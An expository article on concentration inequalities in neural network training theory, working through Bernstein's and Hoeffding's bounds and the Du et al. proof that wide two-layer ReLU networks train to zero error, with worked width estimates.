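# Concentration inequalities in neural network training theory: when sub-exponential tail bounds guarantee convergence and generalisation

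## Wide networks, gradient descent and Bernstein's inequality

A concentration inequality is an upper bound on the probability that a random quantity is far from its average value. The most familiar ones concern averages of many independent terms. For example, the share of heads in ten thousand tosses of a fair coin will almost certainly lie between 48 and 52 per cent, and a concentration inequality bounds the probability that it falls outside that range. The mathematician Sergei Bernstein published several such bounds in the 1920s and 1930s, and a modern form of one of them is used in much of the mathematical theory of how neural networks train.

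That theory tries to explain why neural networks train and predict as well as they do. A neural network is a function with many adjustable weights. Gradient descent starts from random weights and repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that reduces the error on a set of training examples fastest. If the error were a convex (bowl-shaped) function of the weights, gradient descent would reach the minimum for well-understood reasons. For neural networks the error is not convex, and the general theory of non-convex functions guarantees only that gradient descent approaches a point where the slope of the error is zero. In practice it often reaches zero error anyway, even when researchers replace the correct labels with random ones. Networks trained on correct labels also tend to predict well on new data, although they usually have more weights than training examples (they are over-parameterised)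 and could have fitted almost any labels.

Many proofs that training converges or that the trained network generalises concern very wide networks, because the quantities that govern early training are averages over the neurons in a layer. Each neuron starts from its own independent random weights, and an average of m independent terms stays closer to its mean as m grows. Proofs about new data use the same fact, with the n training examples in place of the m neurons. In both cases there is some chance, the failure probability δ, that an average strays too far from its mean and the guarantee does not hold. A proof usually has to control thousands of averages at once, sometimes infinitely many, so the chance that any single one strays must be tiny. That chance depends on the tails of the individual terms, meaning how often a single term is very large.

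### A two-layer network and its tangent kernel

Du, Poczós and colleagues (2018), in *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-Parameterized Neural Networks*, studied one of the smallest networks in which the puzzle already appears. The network takes an input x, a list of d numbers scaled to length 1, and returns

f(x) = (1/√m) Σᵣ aᵣ σ(wᵣ·x),

where r runs over the m neurons of a single hidden layer. The number m is the width. Neuron r has a weight vector wᵣ with d entries and one output weight aᵣ. The function σ is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU: σ(z) equals z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. A neuron is therefore on for an input x when wᵣ·x ≥ 0, and off otherwise, and the record of which neurons are on is the activation pattern for that input. At the start, every entry of every wᵣ is an independent draw from the standard Gaussian distribution, and every aᵣ is +1 or −1 with equal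 chance.

The factor 1/√m keeps the initial output from growing with the width m. The m terms have random signs and largely cancel, so their sum is of order √m, and dividing by √m gives the initial output at any fixed input a variance of 1/2 at every width. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) used the same kind of scaling for deep networks in *Neural Tangent Kernel*. They noted that the factor doesn't change which functions the network can represent, but it shrinks the gradient with respect to each weight, so the connection weights have less influence during training as the layer grows. They compensated with a learning rate of 1.0, which gave behaviour similar to that of an ordinary network of width 100 with a learning rate of 0.01.

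Take n training inputs x₁, …, xₙ with target values y₁, …, yₙ, and write uᵢ for the current prediction f(xᵢ). The squared loss is L = ½ Σᵢ (uᵢ − yᵢ)². Gradient descent replaces each wᵣ by wᵣ − η ∂L/∂wᵣ, over and over, with a small step size η. Suppose for now that the output weights aᵣ stay fixed and only the first layer moves. In the limit of vanishing step size the weights follow a smooth path in time t, and three lines of calculus give the path of the predictions:

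dwᵣ/dt = −∂L/∂wᵣ = Σⱼ (yⱼ − uⱼ) ∂uⱼ/∂wᵣ

duᵢ/dt = Σᵣ ⟨∂uᵢ/∂wᵣ, dwᵣ/dt⟩ = Σⱼ (yⱼ − uⱼ) Σᵣ ⟨∂uᵢ/∂wᵣ, ∂uⱼ/∂wᵣ⟩

du/dt = H(t)(y − u), with Hᵢⱼ(t) = Σᵣ ⟨∂uᵢ/∂wᵣ, ∂uⱼ/∂wᵣ⟩

The first two lines are the chain rule, and the third collects n equations into one, with u and y as lists of n numbers and H as an n × n table. The inner product of the network's weight gradients at two inputs is the neural tangent kernel, a name due to Jacot and colleagues, and the table of its values on the training inputs is its Gram matrix. With ReLU neurons the kernel has a concrete meaning. The gradient ∂uᵢ/∂wᵣ equals aᵣxᵢ/√m if neuron r is on for xᵢ and zero if it is off, and aᵣ² = 1, so

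Hᵢⱼ(t) = (xᵢ·xⱼ) × (the share of the m neurons that are on for both xᵢ and xⱼ at time t).

Two inputs influence each other's predictions to the extent that they point in the same direction and activate the same neurons. With a finite step size, the equation holds approximately, and the correction comes mostly from neurons that turn on or off during a step.

The loss is a complicated function of the weights, but in terms of the predictions most of the complication now sits inside H(t). If H never changed, the equation would be linear and its solution would be u(t) = y + exp(−tH)(u(0) − y). Jacot and colleagues observed that the error then shrinks fastest along the directions in which the kernel has its largest eigenvalues, and took this as a motivation for early stopping. Even when H does change, a lower bound on its smallest eigenvalue is enough. If that eigenvalue stays at or above some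 μ > 0, then

d/dt ‖y − u‖² = −2 (y − u)ᵀ H(t) (y − u) ≤ −2μ ‖y − u‖²,

and the squared training error falls at least as fast as exp(−2μt). No convexity in the weights enters the argument.

So the task is to keep the smallest eigenvalue of H(t) away from zero. At the start, each entry of H(0) is an average over m independent neurons, and its mean is the corresponding entry of a fixed matrix H∞. That entry is the inner product of two inputs times the probability that a random Gaussian neuron is on for both, which is (π − θ)/(2π) for inputs at angle θ. For unit-length inputs, every diagonal entry of H∞ is 1/2. For two such inputs 60 degrees apart, the off-diagonal entry is 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6, and the smallest eigenvalue of H∞, written λ₀, is 1/3. For two inputs one degree apart, λ₀ drops to about 0.003. Du and colleagues proved that λ₀ is positive whenever no two inputs are parallel, but near-duplicate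 inputs make it small, and a small λ₀ means slower guaranteed training and a larger required width.

Moving a symmetric matrix by at most λ₀/2 in operator norm (the largest factor by which it stretches any vector) lowers its smallest eigenvalue by at most λ₀/2. A guarantee therefore requires H(t) to stay within λ₀/2 of H∞ throughout training. First, H(0) must be close to H∞, which concentration inequalities can show because the entries of H(0) are averages of independent random terms. Then H(t) must stay close to H(0). Concentration inequalities no longer apply directly here, because after the first step every weight vector depends on the error and hence on all the other neurons. Proofs usually get around this by showing that the weights hardly move. Each neuron needs to shift by only an amount of order 1/√m, since m neurons each change the prediction by order 1/√m × 1/√m, which adds up to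 a change of order one. With shifts this small, few neurons switch on or off, and H stays nearly constant. This is called the near-initialisation regime, or lazy training. For the two-layer network, Du and colleagues showed that H(0) − H∞ and H(t) − H(0) are both of order 1/√m, which is the core of their proof that such a network trains to zero error.

Jacot and colleagues had established a version of this result for networks of any depth. They compared the network with a simpler model, a weighted sum of fixed random functions, whose tangent kernel is random but stays constant during training because the model is linear in its weights. A real network's kernel is random at the start and also changes during training. They proved that, at least for smooth activation functions, both the randomness and the change vanish as the layers become infinitely wide, and the kernel converges to a fixed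 kernel with an explicit formula. Their theorem is about a limit, so it does not give the width at which the approximation becomes good. Finding that width requires a bound with a failure probability.

The infinite-width limit may not describe working networks well. Mohamadi, Bae and Sutherland (2023), in *A Fast, Well-Founded Approximation to the Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel*, write that convergence to this limit is slow in practice and that infinitely wide networks do essentially no feature learning. They add that practitioners rarely use the scaling the theory favours, mostly because networks trained with it generalise poorly, which they also saw in their own runs. The theorems still hold, but they apply to a particular way of setting up a network.

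### Sub-Gaussian and sub-exponential variables

Markov's inequality is the crudest bound on the chance of a large deviation. A non-negative variable with mean μ exceeds t with probability at most μ/t. Applying this to the squared deviation of an average gives Chebyshev's inequality. An average of m independent terms, each with variance v, differs from its mean by more than t with probability at most v/(mt²). The only assumption on the tails is finite variance, but doubling the width m only halves the bound on the failure probability.

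Much stronger bounds come from applying Markov's inequality to exp(sX) instead, where s is any positive number:

P(X > t) ≤ exp(−st) E exp(sX).

This is Chernoff's method. As a function of s, E exp(sX) is the moment generating function of X. The method suits sums of independent variables because the moment generating function of the sum is the product of the individual ones, so m terms give a bound exponentially small in m. The method needs E exp(sX) to be finite, and the two classes of variable below differ in the range of s where this holds.

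A sub-Gaussian variable has tails that fall at least as fast as a Gaussian's. A sub-exponential variable has tails that fall at least as fast as those of an exponential distribution. Each class has four descriptions that are equivalent up to constant factors in K:

| | Sub-Gaussian | Sub-exponential |
|---|---|---|
| Tail: P(∣X∣ > t) is at most | 2exp(−t²/K²) | 2exp(−t/K) |
| Orlicz norm: the smallest K with | E exp(X²/K²) ≤ 2 | E exp(∣X∣/K) ≤ 2 |
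| Moments: (E∣X∣ᵏ)^(1/k) is at most | K√k | Kk |
| Moment generating function, mean zero: E exp(sX) is at most | exp(K²s²) for every s | exp(K²s²) for ∣s∣ ≤ 1/K |

The Orlicz norm, written ‖X‖ψ₂ in the sub-Gaussian case and ‖X‖ψ₁ in the sub-exponential case, measures a variable's scale and the weight of its tails with one number. In the last row, the two classes satisfy the same bound near s = 0 because any mean-zero variable whose moment generating function is finite around zero has an approximately Gaussian one there, with the first correction term set by the variance. Sub-exponential variables are not guaranteed to satisfy the bound for large s. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2023), a set of lecture notes, illustrates this with the Laplace distribution, for which P(|X| > t) = exp(−t). Its moment generating function is 1/(1 − s²) for |s| < 1 and infinite otherwise.

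Gaussian variables and bounded variables are sub-Gaussian, and so is the output of the two-layer network at initialisation. Each term aᵣσ(wᵣ·x) has a random sign and is no larger in absolute value than a standard Gaussian, and computing its moment generating function gives P(|f(x)| > t) ≤ 2exp(−t²/2) at every width.

Below, "sub-exponential" means light tails, as in the table. In the study of heavy-tailed distributions, such as the Pareto distribution of incomes, the word commonly describes variables whose tails decay more slowly than every exponential, which is nearly the opposite. *Improved concentration bounds for sums of independent sub-exponential random variables* (2022) cautions against confusing the two meanings.

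The main source of sub-exponential variables in neural network theory is multiplication. Let X and Y be sub-Gaussian, rescaled so that both have ‖·‖ψ₂ = 1. Since |XY| ≤ X²/2 + Y²/2,

E exp|XY| ≤ E[exp(X²/2) exp(Y²/2)] ≤ ½ E exp(X²) + ½ E exp(Y²) ≤ 2.

Undoing the rescaling gives ‖XY‖ψ₁ ≤ ‖X‖ψ₂ ‖Y‖ψ₂. The product of two sub-Gaussian variables is therefore sub-exponential, even if they are dependent. In particular, the square of a sub-Gaussian variable is sub-exponential.

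With only the first layer training, none of this is necessary. A neuron contributes either xᵢ·xⱼ or 0 to H(0), a bounded quantity, and Du and colleagues accordingly used only Hoeffding's inequality (for bounded terms) and Markov's. Once the output weights aᵣ train too, the tangent kernel gains a second part,

(1/m) Σᵣ σ(wᵣ·xᵢ) σ(wᵣ·xⱼ),

and each term is now a product of two unbounded sub-Gaussian variables. The same happens in a deep network, where one layer's ReLU outputs, which have no upper limit, feed into the next and the kernel contains inner products of those outputs. It happens again whenever a proof tracks the length of a vector, because squared length is a sum of squares. Products of three or more Gaussian factors have heavier tails still, the sub-Weibull kind that deep networks produce.

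### Bernstein's inequality

*High-Dimensional Statistics* derives the inequality in a few lines with explicit constants. Let X₁, …, Xₘ be independent with mean zero, and suppose each satisfies E exp(sXᵢ) ≤ exp(s²λ²/2) for |s| ≤ 1/λ. The number λ measures the scale of the terms. Write X̄ for their average. Chernoff's method, applied to the sum, gives for every s between 0 and 1/λ

P(X̄ > t) ≤ exp(−smt) Πᵢ E exp(sXᵢ) ≤ exp(m(s²λ²/2 − st)).

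The best choice of s would be t/λ². It lies in the allowed range when t ≤ λ, and then the bound becomes exp(−mt²/(2λ²)), the same as for Gaussian terms. When t > λ the best allowed choice is the end of the range, s = 1/λ. The exponent is then m(1/2 − t/λ), which is at most −mt/(2λ). The same argument for −Xᵢ covers deviations on the other side, and altogether

P(|X̄| > t) ≤ 2exp(−(m/2) · min(t²/λ², t/λ)).

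This is Bernstein's inequality for sub-exponential variables. For small deviations, the average behaves as if its terms were Gaussian. Past t = λ, the bound weakens from a Gaussian to an exponential tail. No proof could avoid this in general, because a single sub-exponential term can have an exponential tail, and the most likely way for a sum to be very large is for one term to be very large.

If we set the right-hand side equal to δ and let q = 2 log(2/δ)/m, the average stays within λ · max(√q, q) of its mean with probability at least 1 − δ. When m ≥ 2 log(2/δ), q is at most 1, so the Gaussian term √q determines the bound. For a failure probability of one in a million, a width of 30 is enough. At the widths in neural network theorems, sub-exponential terms therefore usually weaken the bound by a constant factor compared with Gaussian ones. The heavier tail matters only when a proof has to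 control an extremely large number of events simultaneously.

Duchi, in *Concentration inequalities and tail bounds*, uses two parameters where the derivation above has one: E exp(sX) ≤ exp(s²τ²/2) for |s| ≤ 1/b. Here τ² acts like a variance, and b determines where the tail bound changes from Gaussian to exponential, which for a single variable is at t = τ²/b. For a sum of independent variables, the τ² values add up, while b is the largest of the individual b's. A single term with a large b therefore moves the crossover without changing the Gaussian part of the bound.

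### Hoeffding's inequality and the role of the variance

Hoeffding's inequality is the standard tool for bounded terms. If each of m independent terms lies in an interval of length R, their average exceeds its mean by more than t with probability at most exp(−2mt²/R²). This bound does not apply directly to squared Gaussians, which have no upper limit. But with probability at least 1 − δ all m of them lie below 2 log(2m/δ), so one can truncate them at that level and then apply Hoeffding's inequality. Because the bound depends on R², truncation adds two logarithmic factors to the required width, which Bernstein's inequality avoids.

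Hoeffding's inequality has a second weakness, which shows up even when the terms are bounded: only the range appears in it. A term that is almost always 0 and occasionally 1 gets the same bound as a fair coin. Bernstein's inequality for bounded variables corrects this. In the form given by *An Introduction to Matrix Concentration Inequalities* (2015), restated for averages, m independent mean-zero terms of size at most B and variance v satisfy

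P(|X̄| ≥ t) ≤ 2exp(−(mt²/2)/(v + Bt/3)).

Suppose 10,000 independent events each have probability 0.01. The two-sided Hoeffding bound on the probability that the observed frequency differs from 0.01 by more than 0.005 is 2exp(−0.5) ≈ 1.2, which is uninformative because it exceeds 1. Bernstein's inequality uses the variance, 0.0099, and gives a bound of about 0.00004. Proofs about wide networks often involve rare events of this kind, for example when they bound the fraction of neurons that switch during training.

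Balakrishnan (2019), in *Intermediate Statistics*, puts the gain in another form. With probability at least 1 − δ, the average of m bounded terms with standard deviation σ and range R is within

4σ√(log(2/δ)/m) + 4R log(2/δ)/m

of its mean. The first part scales with the standard deviation and falls like 1/√m; the range appears only in the second, which falls like 1/m. Up to constants this is never worse than Hoeffding's bound, and when σ is close to zero almost all that remains is the 1/m part. Bounds on test error that improve from 1/√n to 1/n exploit exactly this.

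The sub-exponential version of Bernstein's inequality can lose this advantage, because the Orlicz norm is not the standard deviation. Suppose X is 1 with probability one in a million and 0 otherwise. Its standard deviation is 0.001, but its sub-exponential norm, the K that solves exp(1/K) = 1,000,001, is about 0.072, or 72 times larger. The Gaussian part of the bound uses the square of the norm, so a proof that uses only ‖X‖ψ₁ in Bernstein's inequality will require a width thousands of times greater than the variance justifies. *Sharp Concentration Inequalities* (2026) addresses this mismatch by requiring the k-th moment of X to be at most k^(k/α) σ² L^(k−2), where σ is the standard deviation, L separately measures how large single values get, and α = 1 is the sub-exponential case. The older Bernstein condition in Duchi's lectures, which bounds the k-th moment by ½ k! σ² b^(k−2), has the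 same purpose. Theorems differ in which quantity they use, and this choice alone explains some of the gaps between their width requirements.

### A worked example: squared Gaussians

Let W be an m × d matrix of independent standard Gaussians and let x be a vector of length 1. The entries of Wx are independent standard Gaussians Z₁, …, Zₘ, so ‖Wx‖²/m is the average of their squares, which has mean 1. The random layer x ↦ Wx/√m nearly preserves the length of x when this average is close to 1.

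The moment generating function of Z² − 1 is exp(−s)/√(1 − 2s) for s < 1/2 and infinite beyond. A short expansion shows that it is at most exp(2s²) as long as |s| ≤ 1/4, so in Duchi's notation τ² = 4 and b = 4. Chernoff's method gives the exponent m(2s² − st), the best choice is s = t/4, and this choice is allowed for t up to 1. Hence

P(|(1/m) Σᵣ Zᵣ² − 1| > t) ≤ 2exp(−mt²/8) for 0 < t ≤ 1,

a bound that Balakrishnan and Duchi both state. Now put in numbers, with a tolerance of 10 per cent, t = 0.1. For m = 1,000 the bound is 2exp(−1.25) ≈ 0.57, which is hardly a guarantee. For m = 10,000 it is 2exp(−12.5) ≈ 0.0000075. Ten times the width has turned a coin toss into a near-certainty.

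At m = 1,000 the bound is also loose. The average has standard deviation √(2/1,000) ≈ 0.045, so a deviation of 0.1 is a little over two standard deviations and has probability about 0.025. Chebyshev's inequality gives 0.2, which is better than Bernstein's 0.57. Part of the looseness comes from the constant 8, which keeps the formula simple and valid up to t = 1. For small t, the variance of Z², which is 2, suggests an exponent near mt²/4, which would halve the width needed. Exponential bounds are no better than simple ones for a single event of moderate probability, but they become useful when there are many events.

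In a proof about training on n examples there usually are. Suppose the random layer must preserve the distance between every two of the n inputs, to within 10 per cent of the squared distance. There are fewer than n² pairs. The union bound is the plain fact that the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, however the events depend on each other. It gives a total failure probability of at most 2n² exp(−mt²/8). At m = 10,000 and n = 100 this is about 0.07. At n = 1,000 it is about 7.5, so the guarantee has evaporated. Recovering it takes little extra width, though. The total failure probability drops below δ once

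m ≥ (8/t²) log(2n²/δ).

With t = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the widths that Bernstein's and Chebyshev's inequalities require are as follows.

| Training inputs n | Width from Bernstein | Width from Chebyshev |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 11,600 | 200 million |
| 1,000 | 15,300 | 20 billion |
| 1,000,000 | 26,300 | 2 × 10¹⁶ |

Bernstein's requirement grows with the logarithm of the number of events, while Chebyshev's grows linearly. Balakrishnan uses the same calculation to prove the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, under which a random map into m ≥ 16 log(n/δ)/t² dimensions preserves all squared distances among n points up to a factor between 1 − t and 1 + t with probability at least 1 − δ, regardless of the points' original dimension.

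An n × n Gram matrix has n² entries, and the same union bound shows that all of them are close to their means simultaneously. Controlling the whole matrix in operator norm requires more accuracy, because errors of up to ε in each entry can produce an operator norm error as large as nε. An entry-by-entry proof therefore needs each entry to be accurate to order λ₀/n. Since the required width grows like 1/ε², this alone contributes a factor of n²/λ₀².

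### From finitely many events to infinitely many: nets

The union bound fails for infinitely many events, and sometimes no other bound can replace it. *High-Dimensional Statistics* gives the example of an infinite sequence of independent Gaussians, whose maximum exceeds any level with probability one. If the variables are all copies of one another, their maximum equals any one of them. Useful cases lie between these two. Theorists often want a bound that holds for every input on a sphere, or for every weight matrix near the starting point, where the random quantities at neighbouring points are nearly equal.

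An ε-net of a set is a finite collection of its points such that every point of the set lies within distance ε of one of them. The unit sphere in d dimensions has an ε-net with at most (1 + 2/ε)ᵈ points. To bound a quantity over the whole set, a proof can apply the union bound to the net and then show that the quantity cannot change much over a distance ε.

The squared lengths above show how a bound on the net extends to all unit vectors. Suppose ‖Wx‖²/m should be close to 1 for every unit vector x at once. Let A = WᵀW/m − I, where I is the identity matrix. Then xᵀAx = ‖Wx‖²/m − 1, and the largest value of |xᵀAx| over unit vectors is the operator norm ‖A‖. Moving x to another unit vector at distance at most ε changes xᵀAx by at most 2ε‖A‖. Take ε = 1/4, and let M be the largest value of |xᵀAx| on the net. Then ‖A‖ ≤ M + ‖A‖/2, so ‖A‖ ≤ 2M. The largest deviation of ‖Wx‖²/m from 1 over all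 unit vectors is therefore at most twice the largest deviation on the net.

The net has at most 9ᵈ points, and the union bound makes the required width depend on the logarithm of that number, about 2.2d. In dimension d = 100, with M at most 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the required width is 800 × (220 + 5.3), or about 180,000. Controlling pairwise distances among a million fixed points required a width of 26,300. The width grows in proportion to the dimension when the bound must cover all directions, but only with the logarithm of the number of points when it covers a fixed list.

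The number of points in the net also determines which part of Bernstein's inequality a proof uses. Each point must fail with probability below about δ/9ᵈ, so the Gaussian part applies only when the width exceeds a multiple of d. Below that width, the exponential tail governs and the accuracy degrades faster. Extending the bound from the net to nearby points can also be difficult when the quantity is discontinuous. In the ReLU tangent kernel, for example, a neuron that switches on between two nearby inputs changes the kernel abruptly, so a proof that covers every input has to bound how many neurons can switch within a distance ε.

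## A two-layer ReLU network trained to zero error

Du and colleagues fix the n training inputs in advance, so their proof needs no net over the sphere. They still have to handle the abrupt changes in the tangent kernel when neurons switch on or off, and the network width they need depends largely on how they count those switches.

### The theorem and its assumptions

The main theorem covers the two-layer network above. It assumes that every input has length 1, no two inputs are parallel, and every label is at most some constant C in absolute value. The labels need not be related to the inputs. Gradient descent changes only the first-layer weights, and the output signs aᵣ stay fixed. The failure probability δ is over the random initial weights alone, and the proof uses no independence assumption other than the independence of these weights.

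Suppose m is at least a certain constant times n⁶/(λ₀⁴δ³). Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, training with a vanishingly small step size satisfies

‖u(t) − y‖² ≤ exp(−λ₀t) ‖u(0) − y‖² for all t ≥ 0.

With a fixed step size η of order λ₀/n² or less, the squared error after k steps is at most (1 − ηλ₀/2)ᵏ times its initial value. The required width does not depend on the target error. Li and Liang had proved a related result for the cross-entropy loss, but the width it requires grows as the target error shrinks, so their result does not guarantee zero error at any finite width.

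The assumption that no two inputs are parallel ensures that λ₀ is positive. Each input xᵢ defines a function of the weight vector w that equals xᵢ where w·xᵢ ≥ 0 and zero elsewhere. The entries of H∞ are the average inner products of these functions, so λ₀ is positive exactly when a weighted sum of them can be zero everywhere only if all its coefficients are zero. The function for xᵢ jumps across the plane w·xᵢ = 0. If no other input is parallel to xᵢ, this plane contains a point that lies on none of the other planes, and near that point only the function for xᵢ jumps. A sum that is zero everywhere cannot jump, so the coefficient of xᵢ must be zero.

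The inputs are assumed to have unit length for convenience. If their lengths only lie between two positive constants, the required width also depends on the ratio of those constants. The bound on the labels affects only the size of the initial error. Fixing the output signs is a real restriction, but training the first layer is still a non-convex problem. Fixing the first layer instead would make the problem easier, because training the output weights alone is convex.

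### How the proof works

The proof starts by comparing H(0) with H∞. The m independent terms in the entry Hᵢⱼ(0) each have a range of at most 1, and Hoeffding's inequality gives

P(|Hᵢⱼ(0) − (H∞)ᵢⱼ| > t) ≤ 2exp(−2mt²).

The Frobenius norm of a matrix, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, is never smaller than the operator norm. So if all n² entries lie within λ₀/(4n) of their means, H(0) lies within λ₀/4 of H∞ in operator norm, and its smallest eigenvalue is at least 3λ₀/4. By the union bound this happens with probability at least 1 − δ when

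m ≥ (8n²/λ₀²) log(2n²/δ).

This width is only of order n² log(n/δ)/λ₀².

We next bound how far H can drift if no weight vector moves further than some distance R. Since xᵢ has length 1, wᵣ·xᵢ changes by at most R. A neuron can therefore switch for xᵢ only if its starting value wᵣ(0)·xᵢ lies between −R and R. That value is a standard Gaussian, whose density never exceeds 1/√(2π), so it lies in this range with probability at most 2R/√(2π) ≈ 0.8R.

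This argument avoids the dependence that training creates between the weights. Whether a neuron starts within R of its switching point depends only on that neuron's initial weights, so the number of such neurons is a sum of m independent indicators (variables equal to 0 or 1). This count limits the number of switches for every set of movements up to R, including the one gradient descent produces.

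Each neuron that can switch for xᵢ or xⱼ changes the entry Hᵢⱼ by at most 1/m, so the expected change in the entry is at most about 1.6R. Over all n² entries the expected total change is at most 1.6n²R. Du and colleagues now apply Markov's inequality, by which the total is at most 1.6n²R/δ with probability at least 1 − δ. The sum of the absolute entries of a matrix is an upper bound on its operator norm, so if

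R = cδλ₀/n², with c ≈ 0.16,

then H stays within λ₀/4 of H(0) and its smallest eigenvalue stays at or above λ₀/2.

While that eigenvalue bound holds, the squared error falls at least as fast as exp(−λ₀t), and each neuron's speed obeys

‖dwᵣ/dt‖ ≤ (1/√m) Σᵢ |yᵢ − uᵢ| ≤ √(n/m) ‖y − u(t)‖.

The speed falls exponentially too, so the total distance a neuron can ever travel is finite. Integrating gives at most

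R′ = 2√n ‖y − u(0)‖ / (√m λ₀).

(Du and colleagues print this without the factor 2, which makes no difference to the theorem.)

The argument is sound as long as R′ < R, even though the eigenvalue bound assumes that the weights stay within R and the bound on movement assumes the eigenvalue bound. If some weight vector reached distance R, there would be a first moment at which this happened. Until then all weight vectors would lie within R, so the eigenvalue bound would hold and no weight vector would have travelled further than R′, which contradicts R′ < R.

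Rearranging R′ < R turns the whole proof into one condition on the width:

m > 4n ‖y − u(0)‖² / (λ₀²R²).

The last step is to bound the initial error. Each initial output has mean zero and variance 1/2, so the expected squared error is at most (C² + 1/2)n. Applying Markov's inequality again bounds the squared error by order n/δ with probability at least 1 − δ. Substituting this bound and R = cδλ₀/n² gives the theorem's n⁶/(λ₀⁴δ³).

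With a finite step size, neurons can switch in the middle of a step. For each input, Du and colleagues separate the neurons that start further than R from their switching point, and so never switch, from the others. The neurons that never switch produce the update given by the kernel. The others add an error proportional to their number, which the flip count already bounds. The finite step also leaves a term of size up to η²n²‖y − u‖², which forces η down to order λ₀/n². For n = 100 and λ₀ = 0.1, with constants set to 1, η is 0.00001. The theorem then guarantees a million-fold reduction in the squared error after about 28 million steps.

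### The same proof with exponential tail bounds

Du and colleagues write that they used only the simplest inequalities to keep the proof clean, and that a more advanced concentration analysis should reduce the required width. Markov's inequality does not use the independence of the neurons, and both quantities they apply it to have much lighter tails than it allows for.

Take the flips. For a fixed pair of inputs, let sᵣ be 1 if neuron r starts within R of its switching point for xᵢ or for xⱼ, and 0 otherwise. The mean of sᵣ is at most 2R, and so is its variance. These are rare events, the case in which Bernstein's inequality for bounded variables has its advantage. With B = 1, v = 2R and a deviation of R, it gives

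P((1/m) Σᵣ sᵣ > 3R) ≤ exp(−(mR²/2)/(2R + R/3)) = exp(−3mR/14).

A union bound over the n² pairs then shows that every entry of H changes by at most 3R, except with probability n² exp(−3mR/14). The Frobenius norm of the change is at most 3nR, so the weights may move by

R = λ₀/(12n).

This distance is larger than the one from Markov's inequality by a factor of order n/δ. For n = 100 and λ₀ = δ = 0.1, about one neuron in 8 million can switch for a given input with the R from Markov's inequality, compared with about one in 15,000 with the new R.

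The argument comes from Song and Yang (2019), in *Over-parametrization for Learning and Generalization in Two-Layer Neural Networks*, who stress that the whole gain in δ depends on the neurons being independent. With Bernstein's inequality, m must be at least 56(n/λ₀) log(n²/δ), which is about 645,000 in the example. Hoeffding's inequality would require about 830 million, because its exponent contains R² where Bernstein's contains R. Both numbers are far below the final width, so Hoeffding's inequality would have sufficed for this theorem. Bernstein's would be needed only if the other steps of the proof improved a great deal.

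R improves for two separate reasons. Avoiding Markov's inequality gains a factor of 1/δ, and measuring the change in H by its Frobenius norm instead of the sum of its entries gains a factor of n. For a matrix whose n² entries all have size R, the sum is n²R and the Frobenius norm is nR. Gaining the factor of n does not require an exponential tail. Applying Markov's inequality to the sum of the squared entries gives a Frobenius norm of order nR/√δ, and with the old bound on the initial error the width becomes n⁴/(λ₀⁴δ²). Light tails then remove the remaining powers of 1/δ.

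The initial error is the one place in this proof where a sub-exponential variable turns up. Each output uᵢ(0) is sub-Gaussian, with the tail bound 2exp(−t²/2) at every width, so its square is sub-exponential. The n outputs all depend on the same neurons, and Bernstein's inequality does not apply to their sum. It isn't necessary either, because the ψ₁ norm obeys the triangle inequality whether or not the variables are independent. The average of the n squares has a ψ₁ norm no larger than that of a single square, which is at most 8/3 here, and therefore

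‖u(0)‖² ≤ (8/3) n log(2/δ) with probability at least 1 − δ.

This improves on Markov's inequality only when δ is small. At n = 100 and δ = 0.1, it gives about 800, whereas Markov's inequality gives 500. At δ = 10⁻⁶, it gives about 3,900, whereas Markov's inequality gives 50 million.

Inserting both new bounds into the condition on m gives a width of order n⁴ log(1/δ)/λ₀⁴ for bounded labels. Song and Yang obtain the same width apart from the logarithms, n⁴ log³(n/δ)/λ₀⁴, with the same allowed movement, of order λ₀/n, and an initial error of order n up to logarithms. The next table uses n = 100 and λ₀ = δ = 0.1, and sets every constant and logarithmic factor to 1 except the logarithm in its first row.

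| What the width must ensure | Inequality | Width | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| H(0) is close to H∞ | Hoeffding | n² log(n/δ)/λ₀² | 7 million |
| Zero training error | Markov on the sum of entries and on the initial error | n⁶/(λ₀⁴δ³) | 10¹⁹ |
| Zero training error | Markov on the squared entries and on the initial error | n⁴/(λ₀⁴δ²) | 10¹⁴ |
| Zero training error | Exponential tail bounds on both | n⁴/λ₀⁴ | 10¹² |

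The improvement from 10¹⁹ to 10¹² combines a factor of 10,000 from the norm with a factor of 1,000 from the tails. The second factor grows quickly as the allowed failure probability δ shrinks. At δ = 10⁻⁶, the original theorem requires 10³⁴ neurons, while the exponential version requires roughly five times as many as it does at δ = 0.1.

A trillion neurons for a hundred examples is still far too many, and sharper tail bounds cannot help much further because the estimate 0.8R for the probability of a possible flip is nearly exact when R is small. In the remaining n⁴, one factor of n comes from the bound on each neuron's speed, one from the initial error, and two from the Frobenius norm. Reducing these takes information about the data or about how the changes in different entries combine, for instance through concentration inequalities for whole matrices. There is room to reduce the width,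 since Du and colleagues cite a theorem of Soudry and Carmon that every differentiable local minimum has zero error when md ≥ n, although the theorem does not show that gradient descent reaches one.

The required width also depends on the scale of the initial weights. If the entries of wᵣ start with standard deviation κ, the values wᵣ·xᵢ get closer to zero as κ shrinks, and a neuron starts within R of its switching point with probability up to 0.8R/κ. The allowed movement is then proportional to κ, and the required width to 1/κ². Kim, Lozano and Yang (2020), in *A Revision of Neural Tangent Kernel-based Approaches for Neural Networks*, restate a version of the theorem with this factor and argue that it fails when κ shrinks as n grows. They reason that the trained weights stay close to the initial ones, so the trained outputs must stay close to the initial outputs, which tend to zero. This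 inference looks mistaken, because the small movements of all m neurons still add up to a change of order one, so a network whose outputs start near zero can fit its labels.

### The experiment

Du and colleagues also trained such networks on synthetic data, using several widths and running 100 epochs of gradient descent with a fixed step size. The data were n = 1,000 points drawn uniformly from the unit sphere in d = 1,000 dimensions, each with a label drawn from a standard Gaussian. They tracked the training error, the share of the mn neuron-input pairs whose on/off state differed from initialization, and the largest distance any weight vector had moved from its initial value. Wider networks converged faster, and both the share of changed states and the maximum distance were smaller.

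These trends match the proof's predictions and support the mechanism, but they provide little evidence about the width and step size in the theorem. Since λ₀ is never larger than 1/2, the formula with its constant set to 1 gives a width of more than 10¹⁹ neurons at n = 1,000, far more than any computer can train. The step size must also have been much larger than the theorem allows, because an epoch of full gradient descent is a single step, and 100 steps of size λ₀/n² would hardly have changed the error. The labels were pure noise, so the experiment provides no evidence about prediction on new inputs.

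### Random output weights and sub-exponential kernels

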